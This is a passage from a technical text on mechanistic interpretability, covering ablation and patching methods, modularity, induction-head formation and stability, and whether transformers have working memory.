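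As with the image patches, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. For instance, a probe may identify a word many layers later just because the word's embedding is still in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues say that research from 2016 to 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in activations, but they warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what its presence shows. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

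Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. Researchers measure the intact model's score, replace the component's output with a substitute, and measure the score again without retraining. The substitute can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. Zero is sometimes a poor choice. If a neuron's activity normally stays close to 5, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input they never received in training, and that alone may lower the score.

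Matched random controls help separate specific damage from general damage. Suppose removing 100 chosen neurons lowers a model's score on a task by 30 points. Researchers can then remove many random sets of 100 neurons from the same layers, with similar typical activity, and measure how far the score drops each time. If the random sets lower it by 0 to 4 points, the number of missing neurons can't explain the 30-point drop. The sets are matched for activity because a purely random set might consist mostly of neurons that are rarely active. Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that the model needs these neurons for the task, not what information they carry or what they do with it.

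Activation patching gives a more precise answer by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Researchers usually start with two prompts that differ in one detail but have different answers. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The steps are as follows:

1. Run the model on 86 + 15 and save the activation of the component under test.
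2. Run it on 86 + 16 and record how strongly it prefers 101 to 102.
3. Run it on 86 + 16 again, but replace that component's activation with the saved one and let later layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the preference has moved towards 101.

If the preference is the score for 101 minus the score for 102, the share of the effect that the patch restores is:

recovery = (patched preference − preference on 86 + 16) / (preference on 86 + 15 − preference on 86 + 16)

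For example, if the preference is 4 on 86 + 15, −4 on 86 + 16 and 2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 75 per cent. The patch shows that the activation can change the answer in the expected direction, which a probe can't show.

However, patching only reveals components whose activations differ between the prompts. Both prompts ask for a sum, so a component that detects the plus sign has the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes nothing, even if the model couldn't add without it. A patch can also create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, and any response to it doesn't prove that the model normally computes the answer this way.

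### Hidden backups and rival circuits

A component can contribute to an ability even if removing it does no harm. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever that answer's score gets at least 3 extra points, and two attention heads, P and Q, add 4 points each. If either head is removed, the other still adds enough. The model fails only when both are removed, so researchers who ablate one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

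Removing one component can also change what other components do. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues reported an example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy this name to the output. When the researchers knocked those heads out, other heads that had contributed little took over much of the copying. The weights had not changed, but the later heads received different input from the residual stream, so their output changed.

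This kind of compensation makes ablations underestimate what a part does in the intact model. Ablating components together can reveal the backups, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of components. Béna and Goodman note that single-lesion studies, including double dissociations that rest on single lesions, can lead to wrong conclusions about causes.

Redundancy also allows several circuits to explain the same behaviour. In the example with P and Q, a circuit that contains only P produces the right answer, and so does one that contains only Q. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are equally small. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour,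 and that a single circuit could fit more than one account of what it computes.

Removing a part can damage arithmetic far more than other tasks even if the network has many circuits for arithmetic. Multiple circuits are more of a problem for anyone who claims to have found *the* circuit, since a different search might have found another that works just as well.

### Networks that learned 20 tasks at once

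In 2019 neuroscientists trained small recurrent networks on 20 tasks commonly used to study cognition in animals. In some, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus or in the opposite direction. In others it had to indicate which of two stimuli was stronger, sometimes after holding the first in memory. Each network had 256 recurrent units and received a signal specifying the task.

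For every unit and task, the researchers measured how much the unit's activity varied with the stimulus. In their main network, the units fell into about 15 clusters by this measure, which is evidence of selectivity. To test what each cluster did, the researchers lesioned it and tested all 20 tasks again. One cluster was specialised for responding in the opposite direction, and two others for judging stimuli from two different sources. Another served comparisons both with and without a delay, which suggests that training had produced units for steps that several tasks share rather than a separate set for each task. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, a later study of such networks, similarly reports that lesioning one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response.

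Whether clusters formed depended mainly on the activation function, which converts a unit's input into its activity. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80 per cent of the networks using ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, formed over five clusters. Both functions have no upper limit and never output negative values. About 80 per cent of the networks using tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a variant of tanh without negative values, formed only two clusters, the lowest number the method allowed.

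Networks with tanh seemed to lack modules, but Saha and colleagues argue that the researchers had only looked for them in individual units. Suppose that a matters for one task and b for another, and that two neurons have these activities:

neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

Silencing either neuron harms both tasks. But the pair of activities equals a × (1, 1) + b × (1, −1), so removing the direction (1, 1) deletes a and leaves b unchanged. The network's two separable parts are therefore these two directions, not the individual neurons.

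Saha and colleagues tested this idea on networks trained on 11 such tasks. They compared three ways of dividing a network's activity into parts: assigning whole units to each part, rotating the activity first, and applying a more general linear transformation first. They then ablated the parts and calculated an index of double dissociation. For one pair of tasks (responding in the opposite direction and judging which stimulus is stronger), the index in tanh networks was 0.00 for whole units chosen by their selectivity, 0.37 with a rotation, and 0.47 with a general linear transformation. In softplus networks, it was already 0.59 for whole units.

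A more flexible transformation gives researchers more chances to find a separation, so a higher index partly reflects a wider search. But the researchers ran the ablations on data they had not used to find the parts, so the separation is unlikely to be a coincidence. The result also matters for the J-space, which consists of directions rather than neurons and which Anthropic's researchers tested by ablating it.

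### Specialised neurons in large language models

Neuroscientists locate the human language system by comparing people's brain activity when they read sentences and when they read strings of nonsense words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) applied this method to 18 language models and found units that respond more strongly to sentences. Ablating these units severely impaired the models on language tasks, while ablating random units did not. Han and colleagues note that the results were mixed when AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the approach to reasoning.

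Han and colleagues provide the strongest evidence so far for a finer division of labour. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Patching every neuron separately would take far too long, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

importance of a neuron = (its activity on the original prompt − its activity on the altered prompt) × slope

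The slope measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity would change the model's preference for the right answer. For each task, the researchers selected the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons in the MLPs. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains.

They then disrupted the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on the others. To disrupt the neurons, they gave them the activity they would have had on an altered prompt with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 on tasks in other domains. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results. Every comparison disrupted the same fraction of neurons, all of them important for some task, which is a stricter control than disrupting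 a random set.

| Neurons selected for | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The separation was weaker for physical and social reasoning than for language. The averages within a domain also include some very similar tasks. For example, nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and several of those are the same kind of problem written in digits or in words, so we would expect them to share neurons. But Han and colleagues also found substantially more overlap between different kinds of formal task, such as mathematics and code, than between mathematics and physical reasoning.

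Social problems mention people and physical ones mention materials, so the neurons might only reflect vocabulary. To check this, Han and colleagues examined GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the other models and differs in many other ways.

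The training objective did not specify these divisions. The brain might have evolved specialised regions to save energy by keeping most neurons quiet, but a language model's loss has no penalty for using many neurons. Han and colleagues instead propose, without testing it, that separate neurons reduce interference, both when a model has to reason in several ways about one text and when learning one skill might overwrite another.

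Saha and colleagues report that the same neurons in language models handle both grammar and meaning, which is compatible with these results. They were looking for a division within language, while Han and colleagues were separating language from reasoning and counted both grammar and word meaning as language. A model can have mostly separate neurons for language and arithmetic while using the same neurons for two aspects of language.

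Saha and colleagues found separate directions for grammar and meaning, but with weaker evidence than in their recurrent networks. They trained a transformation to place paraphrases close together in one set of directions and sentences with the same grammatical pattern close together in another. They then checked whether a new sentence's nearest neighbours in each set were the right kind of match. This shows that information about grammar can be separated from information about meaning. To show that the model's abilities to process them are also separable, researchers would have to remove each set of directions in turn and find that the model lost the corresponding ability but kept the other.

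### Making circuits easier to separate

Researchers can also change training to make a network easier to divide. Before training, Filan and colleagues sorted neurons into ten groups at random, strengthened the initial weights within groups and weakened those between them. They then trained the network as usual. In pruned networks for handwritten digits, the average n-cut fell from 8.88 to 5.75 with no loss of accuracy. The method was much less effective in convolutional networks.

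In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are forced to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. To find the circuit for a simple task, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark in code, they removed as much of the model as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and many of their neurons and connections had a recognisable purpose.

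These circuits are only partly undesigned. The researchers did not specify how the model should match quotation marks, but they required it to use few connections so that people could separate and understand its circuits. An ordinary transformer has no such requirement and might solve the same task with a mechanism spread over many more components. At a given size, models with sparser weights are also less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off between capability and understandability, but Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than large language models have.

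## How specialised memory circuits form and whether they last

The best-understood memory circuit in language models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so the circuit works in two steps.

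### A lookup in two steps

Suppose a model reads "blue cup red hat blue" and has to predict the next token. If the text is repeating, that token is "cup".

In the first step, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds what it finds there to the residual stream. Each position then carries a label that identifies its predecessor:

| Position | Token | Label |
|---|---|---|
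| 1 | blue | none |
| 2 | cup | after "blue" |
| 3 | red | after "cup" |
| 4 | hat | after "red" |
| 5 | blue | after "hat" |

In the second step, the induction head computes a query from "blue" at position 5. Its keys come from the labels, so the query matches the key at position 2. The head copies the value stored there, which carries "cup", and so raises the score for "cup" as the next token.

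This is a memory read because the pair "blue cup" comes from the text. The weights hold only a procedure, which also works for tokens that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for this with a repeated sequence of random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the right earlier position and raise the score of the token there. The pair is stored in the key-value cache at position 2, with the label in the key and the item in the value. The Neural Turing Machine reads in a similar way, but its engineers built that operation in.

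A single layer of attention can't do this. In the first layer, the vector at position 2 contains the embedding of "cup" and nothing about the word before it. A query for "blue" can find the earlier "blue" at position 1, but it has no way to single out the word that came next. Olsson and colleagues checked this explanation by giving each head a mixed key:

key used at position j = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j−1)

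Each head mixes a token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion set by s, a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. This mixing replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models with mixed keys became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and deeper models with mixed keys improved sooner than usual.

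### An abrupt change early in training

In-context learning means using the text so far to make better predictions, without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability it would with less context.

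Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models is perhaps the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. The change produced a visible bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions before and after it on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. We would expect this mistake from a head that copies whatever followed a word the last time it appeared.

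In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for their largest models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. A third development could explain both. For example, models might learn at this stage to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. The researchers' stronger hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, therefore remains unproven. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) adds that most studies of these heads use tasks whose answer can be copied from the context, and that induction heads alone can't fully explain learning from examples when the answer isn't there to copy.

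### Why the parts appear together

A previous-token head and the head that reads its labels each seem useless without the other. To find out what delays the circuit's formation, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) fixed parts of the circuit in working order from the start of training and watched the rest develop (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*).

Researchers trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the same characters. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could find the right one only in the context. At first it learned to choose between the two labels in the context, which made it right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

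| Parts fixed from the start | How the rest developed |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop in loss over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token step and copying | Close to a smooth decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | A smooth decline |

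No single part had to come first. Singh and colleagues conclude that the circuit has three parts (labelling, matching and copying), each of which a model learns smoothly when the other two already work. The delay comes from having to learn them together. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c stand for the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be

loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

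The push on a is then (1 − abc) × bc. If all three strengths are 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Because the push on each part depends on the strength of the other two, the parts improve very slowly until all of them have grown a little, and then they improve rapidly.

This also explains how the data affect the timing. When the researchers used more kinds of character, matching took longer to learn but copying did not, and when they used more labels, only copying took longer. Both changes delayed the jump, and someone watching only the total loss could not have told them apart.

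The finished network had several induction heads, and removing almost any one of them made no visible difference. Even without the strongest head, accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent, roughly what that head achieved alone. A single head could also learn the task from scratch, but more slowly, so the extra heads seem to have sped up training without being necessary.

### Copying from the context or recognising the source

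Induction heads are useful only if the context contains something worth copying. Chan (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning emerged when items came in clusters and when many classes were rare, and that it was stronger when an item's meaning changed between contexts. Natural language has all these properties. A person's name, for instance, may be rare overall but occur ten times on one page. Such data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, so the architecture matters too.

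A transformer can also adapt to its context without an induction head. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence was generated from one of K tables, which gave the probability that any symbol would follow any other. A network could handle these sequences in two main ways.

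One circuit was an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. If the current symbol is 3, and earlier 3s were followed by 7, 7 and 2, the head gives 7 a probability of two thirds. This works even on a table the network has never seen. According to Gibson and colleagues, the first layer writes each symbol into a "buffer", a separate set of directions in the residual stream of the next position, and the second layer reads from it.

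The other was to recognise which table had produced the sequence and recall it from the weights. They call the circuit for this a task recognition head, though it includes both MLPs:

summary = average over the sequence of λ(previous symbol, current symbol)

prediction = ψ(latest symbol, summary)

The first MLP computes λ, a code for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The second attention layer averages these codes into one vector, and the second MLP, ψ, uses that vector and the latest symbol to make a prediction. When the researchers replaced the vector with one from a sequence that followed a different table, the network made predictions from that table instead, so the vector temporarily holds information that controls later processing. Unlike an induction head, which keeps individual items available for lookup, this circuit compresses the whole sequence into a single vector.

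Which circuit formed depended on the number of tables. With fewer than about 94, the network memorised them. With more, memorising took longer, and the induction head formed first. The circuit that formed first prevailed because training strengthens whichever circuit currently predicts better, which leaves less of the learning signal for the other. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they helped memorisation by telling the network which table was in use, the threshold rose about tenfold.

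They also explain how the induction head starts to form when its parts depend on each other. Symbols in their sequences are slightly more likely than chance to return after two steps, so attending a little to the previous symbol helps even before anything uses the labels. A different statistical bias favours matching. Both biases are weak, but they start both parts developing until the parts reinforce each other and the loss falls steeply. As their theory predicted, when the researchers removed the first bias from the data, attention to the previous symbol grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

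Theories of this kind have so far given different estimates of how long formation takes. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive a time that grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would quadruple the time. In the simplest case Gibson and colleagues consider, doubling the length slightly less than doubles the time. The two groups analyse different tasks and simplified networks, and neither result is a forecast for a large language model. Gibson and colleagues also say that their formula doesn't cover more sophisticated training methods.

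### Gates that nobody built

An induction head retrieves whatever matches, but working memory also needs control over what enters and what comes out. Neuroscientists attribute this control in the human brain to gating, in which an input gate determines what memory stores and where, and an output gate determines which stored item affects the response. An LSTM has gates built into its formula. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a transformer would learn to do the same job without built-in gates.

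They adapted a task that psychologists use with people. The model keeps track of two registers, each holding one symbol. At every step it receives an instruction, a register and a symbol, and must say whether the symbol is the same as the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. If it is "ignore", the register stays as it was. Here, register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3:

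| Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Registers 0 and 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | 5 | Different | 5, 3 |
| Store | 1 | 3 | Same | 5, 3 |
| Ignore | 1 | 4 | Different | 5, 3 |
| Ignore | 0 | 5 | Same | 5, 3 |

The transformer had two layers with two heads each and no MLPs. Its loss covered only the answers "same" and "different". Traylor and colleagues examined one trained model that answered every test question correctly. The first layer combined each step's instruction, register and symbol at one position. In the second layer, the keys worked as an input gate. Steps marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention on average, and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent. The queries worked as an output gate by selecting the relevant register.

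Activation patching confirmed the roles of the keys and queries. The researchers replaced a step's keys with those it would have had if its instruction had been "ignore". Attention moved away from that step in every test, and the answer changed to match. When they patched a query to specify the other register, attention moved to the symbol stored there.

This gate differs from an LSTM's because the transformer's cache keeps every symbol, including the ignored ones, whereas an LSTM with a closed input gate never stores the new content. The network learned to give unwanted symbols keys that later queries don't match. Traylor and colleagues call transformers poor models of human sequence processing, because transformers can attend to any earlier position and so lack the limits of human memory. The task made memory necessary, as it did for the network that had to recall a symbol after a delay,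 but nobody specified that this network should use its keys for storage and its queries for retrieval.

### Stability across further training

A circuit is stable across further training if it survives as the same network goes on learning. It is stable across random seeds if it forms again when researchers retrain the same architecture from different random weights, and across model sizes if smaller and larger networks develop it too. Whether a circuit counts as stable in each case depends on which properties have to stay the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes several, including a component's function, its position in the network and when it develops during training.

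A circuit can keep performing its function after some of its heads stop contributing to it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models, open language models with saved copies from many points in training, over 300 billion tokens. One task was to complete the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Kevin Wang and colleagues used with GPT-2 small, supplying the name that occurs only once. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head stopped being able to continue sequences such as the days of the week, just as a different head became better at it. The model's performance did not get worse.

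The method for finding the name also stayed the same. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and the last group copies the name that remains. At successive points in training, Tigges and colleagues disrupted the heads responsible for each step and compared the damage with the damage from disrupting every component that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for more than 70 per cent in the final step. These shares did not change dramatically after the circuit formed.

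In-context learning can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on images and labels. Each image kept its label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or memorise it. To see which it was doing, the researchers tested it on sequences with reassigned labels, where only copying works. Performance on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million.

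Deeper models also lost in-context learning. Training on more classes slowed the decline, and a moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes postponed it. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, which resembles how weight decay removed memorised answers in models trained on modular addition. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning also persisted when the example in the context exactly matched the one in the question.

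Experiments by Gibson and colleagues suggest when to expect a network to lose its induction head. Between about 94 and 7,000 tables, their networks first developed an induction head and later replaced it with memorised tables, which gave a lower training loss but worse predictions on new tables. Above roughly 7,000, the network could no longer memorise the tables well enough for the switch to lower its training loss. Natural text contains far more patterns than any model can memorise, so on this account induction heads are more likely to last in language models, which fits the constant score that Olsson and colleagues measured. However, the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from a small network and ten symbols. The fading also occurred when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings from a language model, though the task remained artificial.

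### Stability across random seeds

Simple components form at a consistent point in training. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. This attention became strong after about 2 billion tokens in every run, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95 per cent of the variation. The heads' location in the network varied much more. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten runs at each of five model sizes, likewise finds language-model training largely stable, with some exceptions.

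Individual attention heads are less reproducible across training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small transformers of 26 designs, most of them 50 times each. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern on the same prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and their instability was greater in deeper models and with longer prompts.

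Part of this may be due to the measure, because heads in the first and last layers resemble one another, which makes a close match easier to find there than among the more distinctive heads in the middle. But in deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more to the model than other heads in the same layer, so the instability isn't confined to heads that do nothing. Weight decay made heads considerably more reproducible. The residual stream was also much more stable than the heads, so its contents may be similar across training runs even when different heads write them. This is encouraging for research on the J-space, although the study did not examine its directions.

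Some circuits form in one run and not in another. When Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models on the register task, five answered every question correctly and the rest scored between 94 and 99.99 per cent. Three of the five perfect models quickly passed both patching tests for gating, but many of the others failed them, with scores as low as 49 per cent. The models that failed must have found another method that usually works, so the gate is one solution among several, even for a task designed to require it. Gibson and colleagues saw a similar split among 64 runs on the same 94 tables. Some developed an induction head early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps.

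### Stability across model sizes

When a circuit forms depends little on the model's size. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models, followed by the heads that copy names between 2 and 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster, and on the task with John and Mary, models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned more slowly than some smaller ones. Trott, however, found that previous-token heads appeared somewhat earlier in larger models, developed faster and reached higher peaks.

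Models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights all used the same three steps to find the name, though the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect the repeated name. The 70-million-weight model never learned the task. Larger models used more components in each circuit.

All these models belong to one family and learned from the same data in the same order of difficulty and frequency, which could itself explain why they acquired skills at similar times. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could manage, and they warn that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may not show the same consistency.

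## What working memory means in a transformer

Induction heads retrieve earlier items and learned gates select among them, so transformers have some kind of memory. Whether any of it counts as working memory depends on what psychologists mean by the term and which part of the network we compare with it.

### Five criteria from psychology

Someone adding 47 and 38 in their head has to hold both numbers, add the units, keep the 5, carry the 1 and add it to the tens. They can forget the carried 1 as soon as they have the answer. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that people do this with a working memory that both stores and processes information. In their model, one component holds sounds, another holds visual and spatial information, and a central executive directs attention. Silently repeating a telephone number refreshes its sounds, which would otherwise fade within seconds.

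Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that adults can hold only about four items in working memory when they can't rehearse or group them, although one item can be a familiar whole, such as a word. He also sees working memory as the currently active part of long-term memory, with a few items in the focus of attention. This view is easier to apply to a neural network because it doesn't require a separate component for working memory.

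These accounts suggest five criteria for working memory. It is temporary, keeping its contents only as long as the task needs them. It is flexible enough to hold whatever the task involves, including combinations the system has never met. Many processes can use its contents, so a person with a number in mind can say it, add to it or compare it with another. It is controllable, which means the task determines what goes in, what stays despite distractions and what comes out. It is also limited to a few items at a time.

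Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies a similar list, taken from research on conscious access, to the J-space. That list also requires that the contents can be put into words. Working memory in general doesn't require this, since people can hold a tune in mind without having words for it.

The capacity limit is the most doubtful of the five, because it may be a fact about brains rather than part of what working memory does. Someone who could hold forty items would simply have a better working memory. But a system that can keep everything has less need to select, and selection is a large part of control.

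### Four candidate stores

A transformer's weights contain what it learned in training, such as how many legs a spider has. They don't change during a conversation, so they correspond to long-term memory.

The key-value cache stores keys and values from earlier positions while the model processes a text. It can hold names and numbers that never occurred in training, but attention heads can read only the keys and values from their own layer. The model also has only partial control over this memory. A transformer that Traylor and colleagues trained to track two registers learned to ignore unwanted symbols, but those symbols stayed in the cache.

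The residual stream at one position is available to every later layer, and components can remove content from it by adding the negative of that content. But the stream lasts for only one pass through the layers. The next position starts from the embedding of its own token, and any information from earlier positions has to come through attention.

The fourth candidate is text that the model writes for itself. Each token it writes becomes the input at the next position, where processing starts again from the bottom layer. The model can write down anything it has words for. It can't delete what it has written, but it can add a correction.

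| Criterion | Weights | Key-value cache | Residual stream at one position | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | No | Yes, for the length of the text | Yes, for one pass | Yes, for the length of the text |
| Flexible in content | No, fixed after training | Yes | Yes | Yes, if words can express it |
| Usable by many processes | Partly, by whatever passes through that layer | Partly, by heads in the same layer | Yes, by all later layers | Yes, by all layers at later positions |
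| Controllable | No | Partly, heads select but don't delete | Partly, components add and remove | Mostly, but without deletion |
| Limited to a few items | No | No, it grows with the text | Unclear, though its width is fixed | No, only by the length of text allowed |

None of the four clearly meets every criterion. The cache and the residual stream combined come closer to doing so than either does alone. The cache keeps an item from one token to the next, and attention brings it into the residual stream when a later computation uses it. We can't infer how many items the stream can hold at once from its width, because superposition lets it store more concepts than it has dimensions. Anthropic claims that a small part of the stream's contents, the J-space, has the properties of a workspace.

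### How large the stores are

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released as an open model in August 2026, has about 30 billion weights. According to Interfaze's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a page listing its specifications, it has 52 layers, two key-value heads in each layer, a head dimension of 128 and a residual stream 6,656 numbers wide. The amount it caches for each token is:

numbers per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension

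= 2 × 52 × 2 × 128 = 26,624

The 2 at the start counts one key and one value. The result is exactly four times the width of the residual stream. It would be 64 times the width if each of the model's 32 query heads had its own keys and values, but 16 query heads share each set. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios from 6.9 to 56 for six smaller models.

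Muse Glimmer needs to keep only some of these numbers for old tokens. Hugging Face's *muse glimmer*, the documentation for the model's code, describes a repeating pattern of three layers that attend only to the latest 2,048 tokens and one that attends to the whole text. Only 13 layers therefore need keys and values for older tokens, or 6,656 numbers per token, the same as the width of the stream. After 100,000 tokens, the cache holds about 706 million numbers, roughly 106,000 times as many as a single residual vector. These numbers can't be compared directly with Cowan's four, which counts items, but a cache that grows with the text has nothing like the human limit.

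The cache contains only information that was already in the residual stream, because each layer computes its keys and values from that stream with fixed weights. Qasim and colleagues deleted the cache and had the six models reprocess the whole text for every new token. The models produced the same 30 tokens as with the cache, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

Qasim and colleagues also say that one stored residual vector per token can replace the keys and values of all layers, but a vector saved at layer 10 gives only that layer's keys directly. To get layer 30's keys from it, the model must run the layers in between again, including their attention to earlier positions. Saving the vector that enters each layer would avoid this, but in Muse Glimmer it would take 346,112 numbers per token, 13 times as many as the cache. The cache is smaller because each layer keeps only 512 numbers computed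 from the 6,656 in its vector. That layer's heads at later positions can't use whatever the keys and values leave out.

### Up through the layers and forwards through the text

Information at each position moves up through the layers, and attention carries it forward to later positions. It never moves down to earlier layers. If layer 30 computes a result at one position, later positions can use it only from layer 31 onwards, even a thousand tokens later. The result can reach layer 5 only if the model writes it as a token.

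Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this restriction in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out before it has to produce something people can interpret, such as a token. Operations that run in parallel count as one step. For instance, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

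For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer prompt gives the model much more to work with but hardly any more depth. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens, because each step can continue from the state that the previous step left behind.

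The bound counts elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and recalling a single fact takes a great many of them. It shows that silent reasoning has a limit, but not how many facts a model can recall before reaching it.

### When the first step comes too late

Questions that require two facts illustrate this limit. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six models with 32 to 80 layers. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song or the word "performer", since the model might be guessing.

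To find out when the intermediate answer appeared, the researchers took the vector at "Imagine" from each layer and inserted it into another prompt, which led the model to describe what the vector represented. They recovered intermediate answers such as "John Lennon" in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly from early layers. Final answers appeared later, at the last position. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9.

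Models sometimes failed two-step questions even though they could answer each step separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that in these cases the first step finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Four of the six models showed a delay, but in the other two the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

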